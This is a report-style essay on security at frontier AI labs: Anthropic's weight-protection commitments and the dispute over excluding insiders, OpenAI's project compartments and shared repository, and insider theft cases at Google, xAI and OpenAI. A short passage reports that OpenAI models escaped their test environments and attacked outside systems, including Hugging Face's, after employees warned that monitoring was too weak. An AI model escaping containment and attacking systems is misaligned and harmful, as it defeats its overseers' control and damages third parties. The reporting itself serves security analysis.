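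Anthropic also has to move weights itself. At 10 megabits a second, sending a 1-terabyte model to each data centre that serves customers would take more than nine days, so the lab must keep a faster, approved route. Anthropic lists a control that stops anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. But customers can also use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and copies of the weights run on machines those companies own. A limit on Anthropic's outgoing traffic does little to stop someone with physical access to one of those machines from copying them.

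### The dispute over insiders

Anthropic's policy in May 2025 required the company, under ASL-3 security, to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers included criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The policy excluded states that specifically target Anthropic, and roughly ten other groups with comparable resources.

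On May 14, about a week before the release of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude more insiders. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends on access, not skill. It covers any insider who has persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access to them. This includes a junior researcher who can request access, but not a skilled hacker who has no access and can't request it.

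Anthropic gives two reasons for the change in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). First, the weapons threat it had in mind involved many people using an unguarded model, which it considered more likely to result from a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the model's restrictions) than from theft. Second, it thought the few employees capable of theft did not affect the risk much. The first reason is fairly persuasive, but the second is weaker because a single thief could give everyone an unguarded model by publishing the weights.

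Researchers with access to the weights were still restricted despite the exclusion. Two-party authorization applies to exactly these people and would hinder one who acted alone. But Anthropic promised less about how well its controls would work against them, which allowed it to avoid harsher measures such as limiting access to a few dozen people or supervising everyone who works with the weights. The change therefore probably spared researchers some inconvenience. RAND's Security Level 3, by contrast, is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal groups.

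In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company had promised more than it could deliver. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) covered theft by corporate espionage teams, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft could have such teams. The weights run in these companies' ordinary data centres. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, a team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and Habryka believed that a competent team could then read the weights from memory. He pointed to a paper in which Anthropic had set out the hardware protections needed to prevent this, and inferred that existing data centres did not yet have them.

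Habryka thought a theft was unlikely. He put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 percent. He did not call Anthropic's arrangement reckless, but he objected to it because he thought a written commitment should mean what it appears to mean.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed models, including cloud services, and had made no exceptions for partners. He could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka answered that Anthropic would be in compliance if this meant that its providers could not extract the weights even with an executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton then replied briefly that the May 14 change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

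Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, gave a fuller version of the second argument. He read "insider" to include people at partner companies who have authorized access, and considered Habryka's scenario outside the policy's scope. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from their partners. When Habryka objected that the footnote referred to access to the systems, not the weights, Karnofsky said he had understood it to mean authorized access to the weights. He had asked colleagues why the wording was different and still did not know.

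Under this clarification, only people with authorized access count as sophisticated insiders, so the promise does not exclude most data-centre staff, and Anthropic has to be protected against them. Karnofsky accepted this and said that, as far as he knew, the company was protected against them, though he was not up to date on all the details and the judgement was not his to make. This defence is hard to combine with the earlier one, that the promise did not cover the cloud companies' staff.

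Habryka has the better case on what the words mean. Anthropic's list of attackers refers to "internal employees", and its policy covers partners' data centres in a separate requirement on third-party environments. Few readers would guess that "insider" includes a technician at Microsoft. Karnofsky pointed out that some official definitions of insider risk cover anyone with authorized access, but that supports only his narrower reading.

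The public evidence does not settle whether the providers could take the weights. Anthropic required partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insider threats and approval for access to deployed models. Another reply in the discussion cited Amazon's Nitro system, which Amazon designed so that none of its own staff can read customers' data, and a review by an outside security firm that found no gaps in that claim. This is decent evidence about Amazon, but it is weaker evidence about a team that has permission to open the machines, and it does not cover Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's paper on better hardware shows that it wanted stronger protection, but not that the existing protection would fail.

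Habryka's conclusion also depends on interpreting a loose standard strictly. Anthropic promised protection against "most attackers' attempts", and a cloud provider stealing from its own customer on an executive's orders is a very unusual attacker. The post shows that the commitment was ambiguous on an important point and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about what it meant, but it doesn't show that the company broke it.

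Another commenter noted that criminal hackers often begin by taking over an employee's account. If a large share of technical staff can request access to weights, a lab cannot be well protected against criminals unless it is also fairly well protected against its own staff, or at least against their accounts. Short-lived permissions, second approvers and bandwidth limits help whether a researcher or a thief is using the account. Leaving insiders out of the standard may therefore reduce friction for researchers less than it appears to.

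### The rewritten policy of 2026

In its original policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic argued that one lab's restraint achieves little if other labs don't exercise it too. Google DeepMind makes a similar argument in its own framework.

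Anthropic has kept the ASL-3 protections but made them more flexible. In version 3.4, effective from July 2026, the company says it will maintain or improve them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It may change the details if the replacement is at least as robust, and it promises to publish updates in its regular risk reports. It has stopped writing fixed lists of controls for future capability levels, an approach it found "overly rigid".

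Researchers could gain from this, because Anthropic could replace a control that turned out to be burdensome and not very useful without breaking a published rule. But outsiders lose a checklist and have to rely on Anthropic's judgement that the new arrangement is as strong as the old one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about how the policy handles model releases. He writes that Anthropic promises to make a good argument that a model is safe, and then decides for itself what counts as a good argument.

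The rewrite did not resolve the dispute over insiders. Anthropic's risk report that February still excluded sophisticated insiders, and still defined them by access to "systems that process model weights", the phrase Karnofsky had been unable to explain three months earlier. But the company's reason had changed. In 2025 it had said that the threat did not warrant protection against these people, whereas it now said that defending against them would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

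Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, developers prevent even malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, from gaining any significant ability to cause a catastrophe. It presents this as a recommendation for the industry that it cannot promise to follow alone. Its own plans rely more on monitoring people than on restricting their access. By January 2027 it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour by staff and models.

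Anthropic also said in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on isolated networks, and that the bandwidth limits were a step in that direction. By May 2026 it was sceptical that such networks would be feasible within one to two years, but it still built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security. According to an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026), the company spent most of this effort running workloads in test environments to find out how much productivity would be lost. It plans to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon, but the update includes no such plan for research and no figure for the productivity lost.

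## Who could see projects and code inside OpenAI

A lab that wants to keep the ideas behind a model secret has to limit who hears about them, because a bandwidth limit cannot protect ideas. In 2025, people close to OpenAI complained to the Financial Times that the company's secrecy had become very tight. In 2026, others complained to Reuters and The New York Times that its security had been too weak. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources.

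### Information tenting and the o1 project

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had overhauled its security, vetting staff more closely and controlling sensitive information more strictly. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, OpenAI began the overhaul in 2024 and sped it up after DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers.

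The internal restrictions would not have stopped distillation, which needs only the answers OpenAI already gives its customers. DeepSeek's model probably mattered more as a sign that a rival was close behind and interested in OpenAI's methods. A source close to the security team said the episode made the company "much more rigorous", according to Cryptopolitan's *OpenAI scales security to protect IP from Chinese foreign espionage threats* (2025). OpenAI denied that any single incident prompted the tighter security. The dates partly support this denial, since the best-known secret project began before DeepSeek's release.

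OpenAI's o1, codenamed Strawberry, was trained to reason through a problem at length before answering. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying* reports that OpenAI applied information tenting to the project. Team members had to confirm that anyone they spoke to was in the same "tent" before discussing the project in an open part of the office. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that the tent also covered code and data.

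Limits on conversation made sense for o1 because much of its value lay in how OpenAI trained it. A rival that learned the method could apply it to its own model without stealing any weights.

OpenAI also installed fingerprint scanners on certain rooms in its San Francisco office. The scanners delay authorized researchers by only a second or two, but colleagues from other teams who used to drop in with questions now have to arrange to meet elsewhere.

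Accounts differ on how OpenAI kept systems offline. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI cut off parts of its infrastructure from outside networks, while Cryptopolitan reports that it kept much of its proprietary technology offline. The Decoder describes internal systems that stay offline unless someone approves a connection, which is the only one of the three descriptions under which a researcher could ask for an exception.

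OpenAI's deny-by-default egress policy, which blocked outbound connections unless they were approved, fits The Decoder's description. Its stated purpose was to protect model weights. OpenAI had described much the same rule for its research clusters in June 2024, so the Financial Times report suggests that the company had extended the rule or enforced it more strictly, but doesn't show that the rule was new in 2025. The accounts don't include the number of approved connections.

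### What closed projects cost researchers

One person told the Financial Times that at OpenAI "you either had everything or nothing". That happens when a project has a single list of cleared people. An engineer who needed only the project's test results would have to either do without them or be added to the list and also learn about its data, training method, code, schedule and product plans.

With a separate list for each part, there are 64 possible combinations of access instead of two, so the lab can match access to each person's job. But somebody has to maintain six lists and judge six kinds of request. OpenAI seems to have moved in this direction. The same person said that, over time, more people learned about the parts they needed without learning about the others. The company apparently reduced friction by making its rules more detailed. None of the accounts covers who decided which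 people could join a tent or how long a decision took.

SiliconANGLE reports that the compartments made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development, but it gives no measurements or example of a delayed project. The likely harms are duplicated work and missed ideas.

Suppose a team inside a tent uses 500 chips for two weeks, or 168,000 chip-hours, and learns that a certain way of scoring a model's reasoning makes training unstable. In an open lab, a short note would warn every other team. If the result stays in the tent, another team with the same idea may use just as many chip-hours to reach the same failure. Failed experiments are especially easy to repeat because they are recorded only in notes and conversations, whereas successful methods eventually show up in a finished model. When chips are scarce, the repeated experiment also takes computing time from other projects.

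A research leader with access to both tents could notice the duplication but might be unable to tell the second team why its idea won't work. The team would then have to drop a promising idea because it was told to, without learning what went wrong.

A researcher is less likely to get a useful answer when fewer colleagues hear the question. Suppose one researcher in 50 would recognise a particular fault. If a researcher describes it to 300 colleagues, about six should recognise it. If only the 20 colleagues in the project's tent hear about it, the chance that at least one recognises it is about a third. This assumes that relevant knowledge is spread evenly across the lab. The tent's members are probably more likely than most to know the answer, so the real loss should be smaller for ordinary faults. It may be larger for unusual faults, where the useful clue comes from an unrelated project.

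A lab could regain some of the benefit of open discussion without opening its restricted projects ("tents") to more staff. For example, it could circulate a list of failed methods with the project names removed. The list would still reveal what the lab was trying, so its editor would need clearance for every project on it.

### The shared repository and research notes

By contrast, the Reuters investigation of November 2026, published in The Indian Express, reported that some staff had raised concerns about OpenAI's security since before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said these employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about the company's technology.

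Their main example was the shared code repository. It exposed even sensitive projects that had nothing to do with an employee's own work.

The shared repository also lets an engineer who repairs a shared tool find and test the projects that depend on it before making the change. With separate repositories, each project may keep an older copy of the tool and get the fix later or never. An engineer without access to a project cannot check whether a change will break it. Splitting the repository would therefore protect project details but lead to extra repairs and some avoidable faults.

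The repository was so dense that an intruder would once have struggled to find anything useful, which may have given it some protection, but AI agents can now search that much material. In July 2026 three researchers at Hacktron AI, a security company, used an Anthropic model to break into ChatGPT accounts belonging to several OpenAI employees. Hacktron said the researchers also reached internal systems, including the repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

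The break-in is better evidence that the repository was exposed than the employees' complaints are, because outsiders reached it. It doesn't show how much they could read or whether they could have found the details of an important model.

OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The five people said some employees worried that a determined intruder could find crucial information there. One of them and OpenAI said the company had since restricted access to sensitive work. Old discussions help researchers learn why an earlier team abandoned a method, so restricting access to those discussions makes researchers more likely to repeat past failures.

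OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. This answers only part of the complaint, which also concerned individual changes that employees made to sandboxes and other tools. OpenAI has not said how often it reviews them. If a company reviews a tool every three months, a faulty change made at a random time will go unexamined for about six weeks on average. Checking each change before it takes effect would close that gap, but would make researchers wait every time they adjust a sandbox.

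OpenAI's reply about the repository also addresses only part of the employees' concern. The shared repository does not contain model weights, which is reassuring about theft of a finished model, and OpenAI said it does not contain critical details of its models either. But the employees were worried about technical knowledge in general, and a competitor could still learn which methods OpenAI was pursuing by combining details that are not critical individually.

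### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner was an early member of OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", about the danger that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. In a June 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he had considered OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing weights or key algorithmic secrets. He had shown the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, most of whom told him it was helpful.

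Aschenbrenner thought that people paid too little attention to secrets. He argued that the theft of GPT-4's weights would not matter much, although labs needed to start work early on protecting the weights of later models. The theft of secrets already mattered, in his view, because it could erase a lead that a lab had built through better methods. His complaint supported the kind of secrecy that OpenAI later imposed through information tenting.

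He said that a major security incident a few weeks later led him to share the memo with a couple of board members. By his account, leaders were very unhappy about this, human resources gave him a formal warning, and an HR employee told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party. He conceded that he had probably not been at his most diplomatic. Cryptopolitan reported that in 2025 some unnamed insiders and observers similarly feared that OpenAI's new policies would bring undue scrutiny of staff of Asian descent.

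OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024 and told employees that he had leaked information. He said the supposed leak was a document of ideas about safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential in the document, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was already public, since the company had announced a four-year plan for its superalignment work.

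OpenAI also accused Aschenbrenner of being unforthcoming during its investigation and objected to his conversations with outsiders about AI policy. But he said the company had told him explicitly that he would have received only a warning if he had not already had one over the memo. He had no agreement with OpenAI that prevented him from saying so. He had turned down equity worth close to $1 million because he did not want to sign the non-disclosure agreement it required.

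Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that OpenAI did not respond to questions about the employee's account. A month later, OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois told The New York Times that his concerns had not led to his departure and that the company disagreed with many of his claims. CryptoSlate quotes her as saying that OpenAI had addressed "this incident" and told its board about it before he joined.

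She was referring to the 2023 forum breach. Fortune (2024) reports that this breach prompted Aschenbrenner's memo to the board, and Reuters also places the breach before he shared the memo. But Jackson reports that OpenAI told all its staff about the breach in April 2023, and the company did not announce the superalignment team until July, so it seems unlikely that he wrote a memo at OpenAI a few weeks before the breach.

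A footnote to the podcast transcript may explain the difference. According to it, an earlier link was not to the incident Aschenbrenner meant. He may have been describing another incident that the press accounts confused with the forum breach. If so, OpenAI was partly rebutting a claim he had not made. This is a guess, because the footnote does not identify the right incident.

The two sides may disagree less about Aschenbrenner's dismissal than it first appears, because OpenAI could have objected to how he raised his concerns without objecting to the concerns themselves. That distinction would do little to reassure an employee who thinks management has ignored a warning, since the board is the obvious place to take it next. Because Aschenbrenner had a reason to present his dismissal in the best light and OpenAI had a reason to deny that it punished a warning about security, the written warning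 would be much better evidence than either side's public statements.

His case also shows a drawback of relying on custom to control what researchers share. Aschenbrenner said colleagues sent safety ideas to outside researchers all the time, so he had little reason to expect trouble. A formal approval step would have delayed his request for feedback, but he would have learned from it what OpenAI considered confidential.

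OpenAI also told Reuters that the hacker in the forum breach had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. This limits how serious the breach was, but it also supports the employees who complained about wide access, because channels that everyone could read apparently contained details that a hacker thought worth taking.

### The insider-risk layoffs and the warnings about tests

In 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had laid off some members of its insider-risk team, which tries to stop employees from passing weights and other secrets to outsiders. According to Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, OpenAI confirmed the layoffs and said it had to adapt to a wider range of threats as it grew. Zafar does not say how many people OpenAI laid off or who took over their work.

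The insider-risk layoffs seem odd in a year when OpenAI was restricting access to projects. Information tenting limits what each employee can learn, while an insider-risk team looks for misuse by people who already have access. A lab that cuts the team and adds more tents shifts more of the burden of preventing leaks onto honest researchers. OpenAI may have given the team's work to another team or to monitoring software, so the layoffs alone don't show that its protection became weaker. The arrest of an OpenAI engineer in October 2026, on a charge of hiding a recording device in a conference room, makes it more important to know who was doing that work.

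The New York Times report of September 2026 was about the monitoring of models during tests. According to Enikos' *OpenAI*, a Greek account of the report, two employees emailed managers to warn that the company was not watching its most advanced models closely enough. The tests were meant to measure what the models could do and check that they stayed contained. The employees said that managers told them testing had to go as fast as possible to keep the release on schedule, and that the company added no further safety protocols at the time.

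Months later, OpenAI models left their test environments and attacked outside systems, including Hugging Face's. The warnings now look well founded, but whether the extra monitoring would have prevented the attack depends on what the employees wanted OpenAI to monitor and how quickly somebody could have stopped a test. If it would have, managers avoided a delay before the release but ended up with a much larger disruption to research after the attack.

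In the report, employees said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. A president has to consider release dates as well as security, so this arrangement probably gave schedules more weight than they would have under RAND's advice for SL4, which lets the security team refuse compromises. It is unclear from the report whether Brockman or Stuckey handled the two employees' warnings.

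Outside security researchers told the newspaper they had found weaknesses that could expose employees' communications, internal code and customers' private chats, and that OpenAI did not take their first reports seriously enough. The technology chief of Abundant Security, a security company, said OpenAI resembled a research lab that had grown extremely fast and paid more attention to competition than to securing its infrastructure.

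OpenAI generally answers such criticism by saying that it spends heavily on security. In 2025 it told the Financial Times that it was "investing heavily" in its security and privacy programmes, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. Its spokeswoman Elana Widmann told Reuters much the same in 2026 and said that the company's recent actions showed its security programme was working. Neither statement includes a figure, whereas Anthropic has published the share of its staff who work in security.

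In November 2026 OpenAI announced another internal "security sprint". It had already moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. In its post, which appears in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, the company says it more than quadrupled its rewards for outsiders who report critical flaws. Exceptional reports can earn up to $172,000.

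OpenAI also arranged for Cathedral Systems, a security startup, to test its defences. In late October, Cathedral had said that it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records. Research discussions in widely used messaging tools are therefore probably a problem beyond OpenAI.

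### Whether the complaints conflict

The complaints mostly concern different systems and, in part, different years.

| Complaint | When the problem arose | What it concerned | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access was all or nothing | 2024 to 2025 | Secret projects such as o1 | Access became more selective, according to the person who complained |
| Too many people could see project details | From before late 2022 | The shared repository, GitHub and Slack | OpenAI says it uses separate repositories for much of its most sensitive work and has restricted access |
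| Nobody regularly reviewed internal tools | Before OpenAI began regular reviews | Sandboxes and other research tools | OpenAI says it now reviews them regularly |
| Models under test needed closer monitoring | Months before the 2026 attacks | Tests of the most advanced models | Managers put the release schedule first, according to two employees |

OpenAI's statement about separate repositories roughly describes a company that guards a few important projects closely and leaves most of its other work open. A researcher without access to the o1 project could then rightly find the company too secretive, while a colleague who looked through the shared repository could rightly find it careless.

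The two sets of complaints overlap on the code for secret projects. SiliconANGLE reports that information tenting separated code between teams, whereas the people who spoke to Reuters said that the shared repository revealed details of sensitive projects. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI kept o1's code outside the shared repository, but the published accounts don't establish where it was. If some of it was in the shared repository, researchers outside the tent could read parts of the code but could not discuss the project with its team. OpenAI would then have given up the benefit of open discussion without getting much secrecy in return, because a spy has more reason than a busy colleague to spend a long time searching the repository.

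Even a separate repository may not hide everything, because secret projects often need changes to shared tools. For example, a new function that scores very long chains of reasoning could suggest what a team is working on. OpenAI could copy the shared tools into the tent and change them there, but the team would then have to maintain its own versions.

The remedies conflict more directly. Dividing the shared repository into compartments is the obvious way to protect it, but would subject researchers to more of the secrecy that the person quoted by the Financial Times disliked. Narrower access lists would help, since an engineer could open one part of a project without joining the whole tent. But someone would still have to decide on each request, and the lists would do little to help a researcher who does not know which project contains the answer.

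OpenAI could respond to the two employees' complaint about test monitoring by watching its models more closely. The tests might take longer, but OpenAI would not have to hide any project from its researchers.

It could also leave more of the repository open and record who reads what. An account that opened the code of 40 unrelated projects in one night would deserve a closer look, whether an employee or an intruder was using it. Such a system would not slow most researchers down, though some might dislike having their reading recorded. It would not stop a patient insider who read a little each day, and someone, normally an insider-risk team, would have to investigate the alerts.

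## Insider cases and personal devices

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files to a personal account. Google had logs and an investigator to follow them up at the time, but it took 19 months to discover the full extent of what he had done. A jury has heard the evidence in Ding's case, so it is more reliable evidence of how insider controls work and fail than any company statement. Two later cases, at xAI and OpenAI, are based on accusations.

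### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. He did not develop models, but his job gave him access to confidential documents about the chips and systems used to train them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 21, 2022 and May 2, 2023. The department's earlier *Indictment* (2024) put the number at more than 500.

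Those figures come from the charges. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* summarizes the trial evidence, which covered more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems built from other companies' chips, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

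None of the seven categories of trade secret in Ding's case was model weights, and a limit on outgoing bandwidth would have made little difference. The Wire China reports that Ding uploaded more than 14,000 pages. Even at a megabyte a page, that is about 14 gigabytes, which would take about three hours to send at 10 megabits a second, and Ding spread his uploads over almost a year.

The Google engineer copied text and screenshots into the notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them. A Google security manager testified that this removed information identifying Google as the source (Eslinger, 2026, *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*). A program allowlist like Anthropic's would probably not have helped, because few companies would block an ordinary notes program.

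In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He let the theft convictions stand and on September 1 sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

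Ding was discussing a job with one Chinese startup when the uploads began, and he later founded another. His lawyers said he took personal notes to remember his work. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he passed the alleged secrets to anyone. The dispute over his motives affected the charges but matters less for the design of controls, because an upload looks the same whoever benefits.

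### When Google noticed

In early December 2023, Google's security staff saw that Ding had uploaded 66 files to a second personal account. Some contained information about employees, so the staff thought he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, questioned him by video on December 8. Ding, who was in China, told Fuller that he had no other job. He signed a statement that he had deleted Google's confidential files, and Fuller closed the case.

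The statement depended entirely on Ding's honesty. The U.S. Department of Justice says he downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26, so he must have done this after signing.

On December 29 Google learned that Ding had presented his startup to investors in Beijing. It suspended his network access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his activity history, where it found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security staff collected the laptop on January 4, three days before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

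If Google had fully searched the logs on December 8, it would have found the earlier uploads three weeks sooner. The search would have placed no burden on other employees, because Google already had the records. But it could not have prevented the theft, since the main uploads had ended in May.

Google's best chance to detect Ding's uploads came on the first day, May 21, 2022, when he uploaded 129 files, almost twice as many as in the batch that attracted attention in December 2023. According to the indictment, Google was already logging transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. An alert based on the number of files sent to a personal account would not have depended on marks that copying could remove.

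Such an alert can overwhelm investigators if it covers everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports the defence's claim that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents Ding copied. Suppose that each day one in 2,000 of them sends at least 100 files to a personal account for a harmless reason, such as backing up family photographs. Google would get 80 false alarms a day and, if each took an hour to check, would need ten full-time investigators for this rule alone. Restricting the alert to 3,000 people who work with chip designs would cut the false alarms to one or two a day.

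Narrower access to documents would have made monitoring easier but would not have kept Ding out, because his job required much of what he read. Prosecutors said that Google had restricted the trade secrets to employees with relevant duties. The defence said that many documents were widely available and that the confidentiality labels were incoherent. The two sides may have been describing different documents. The law required only that Google take "reasonable measures" to protect its secrets, so the verdict doesn't show that its access rules were especially strict.

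Blocking uploads to personal storage would have been a stronger control than an alert. At most labs it would inconvenience staff fairly little, since someone who wants to save a payslip can use a phone. It would be more awkward at Google, whose own storage service holds both work and personal files, so the block would have to distinguish work accounts from personal ones.

Google's systems could also raise an "Impossible Location Signal" when an employee's badge and network connection appeared in different places. While Ding was in China but claimed to be elsewhere, a former intern scanned Ding's badge at his office on December 4, 6 and 8. The last scan was on the day of the video call. The indictment does not state whether the signal went off. Google discovered the scans from camera footage around December 29.

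Prosecutors said that in 2023 Ding also downloaded a voice changer to his work laptop, the day before a startup programme was to phone one of his references. They said he had made up the email account for that reference, a Google vice president. An allowlist would probably have blocked the voice changer and drawn attention to an odd request, but the main uploads had apparently ended by then.

Controls on files could not have removed what Ding remembered. When the head of the first startup asked him about confidentiality in August 2022, Ding replied that Google's documents were restricted but that "knowledge is not" once a person leaves the job. Researchers often move between labs, and when they do, courts have to separate restricted documents from knowledge.

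### xAI's claims against Xuechen Li

xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li on August 28, 2025. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, violating a California computer-access law and committing fraud. By xAI's account, Li sold about $7 million of company stock and quit three days later, taking secrets about its Grok chatbot to bring to OpenAI. The company also says that he admitted this in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). A written admission would be strong evidence, but this description of it comes from the company suing him.

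xAI sued OpenAI separately the next month. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 and dismissed an amended version in June, this time with prejudice, which means that xAI cannot file it again. She ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

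The amended complaint relied partly on OpenAI's questions about Li's past projects. Lin considered such questions routine in hiring, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* quotes her concern that a different ruling could make employers liable whenever they asked about "a candidate's past work". The ruling protects researchers who change jobs, since they could hardly be interviewed otherwise. It also leaves labs with limited legal help against the loss of ideas and more reason to watch files.

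The ruling did not decide whether Li took anything. The current status of the suit against him is unclear, and xAI's claims about his conduct remain allegations.

A lab can check a departing employee's recent transfers before their last day, which affects few people and delays no experiments, but a short review period can miss earlier transfers. Ding's main uploads ended almost eight months before he resigned, so a review of his final 30 days would have found only the December files, while a two-year review would have found everything. The longer search takes more of an investigator's time but requires nothing more from the employee.

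### The recorder at OpenAI

In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. No jury has considered the charge. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to The Indian Express.

According to the complaint, OpenAI staff found the recorder around September 30 behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Investigators believe someone installed it on September 28. Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026) reports that cameras showed Alfozan near the room many times, though he had no authority to enter it or attend meetings there. Prosecutors also say he entered the room on October 5, and that a bag found in the building that day held his wallet, identification and a similar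 recorder, according to Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026).

A court filing also alleges that Alfozan used an internal AI tool at OpenAI to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He also allegedly asked about meeting rooms and their calendars, and about where executives worked. The filing says he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. That contact may suggest a motive, but it doesn't show that he recorded anything for the royal.

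OpenAI dismissed Alfozan and said that it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. That is reassuring about the systems OpenAI can search, but offers little reassurance about the conference room, where executives often discussed unpublished research and product plans.

File controls can't protect a spoken conversation, because it isn't a file until somebody records it. A hidden recorder can avoid the company's network by storing the sound on its own memory for its owner to collect later, or by transmitting over a connection that the company doesn't run. Egress rules, two-party authorization for weights and software on Alfozan's work laptop could all have worked as intended without detecting the device.

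The alleged searches are also hard to catch because employees have good reasons to look up a meeting room or find out who is travelling, and OpenAI's documents were already fairly open to staff. If an AI tool combines details from many harmless documents, a system that checks permission for each document will allow every step. Monitoring could look for an unusual combination of searches, such as executives' calendars, room locations and foreign travel, but assistants and event staff make similar searches every week.

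Prosecutors also cite a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's spouse, which someone used in late September to ask about building and testing an audio recorder. An employer would not normally see prompts on a relative's account, and would have to monitor its employees' families to look for them.

Physical searches work better here. If a lab searches a room once a month, a recorder planted at a random time goes unnoticed for about 15 days on average, compared with three and a half days if the lab searches weekly. OpenAI apparently found this one after about two days, though the installation date in the complaint is an estimate. Searching a few conference rooms hardly disturbs researchers, whereas searching every bag at the entrance does.

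### xAI's monitoring software

Employees' own computers create a different problem, because a lab may have little control over a machine it doesn't own. In July 2025 xAI told the workers training Grok that they had to install Hubstaff, which records computer activity. Those without company devices had to put it on their personal laptops by July 11, according to internal documents seen by Business Insider. They also had to let it take screenshots.

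People Matters describes these workers as "tutors". They mostly taught the chatbot and were not researchers designing new models, so the dispute is weak evidence of how monitoring affects research. dev.ua reports that xAI also said the monitoring was for evaluating performance, which has little to do with stopping theft.

Tutors objected that the order invaded their privacy. Stephens (2025), in *Musk's AI firm U-turns on personal device monitoring policy*, reports that at least one employee threatened to resign, but People Matters reports that at least one resigned.

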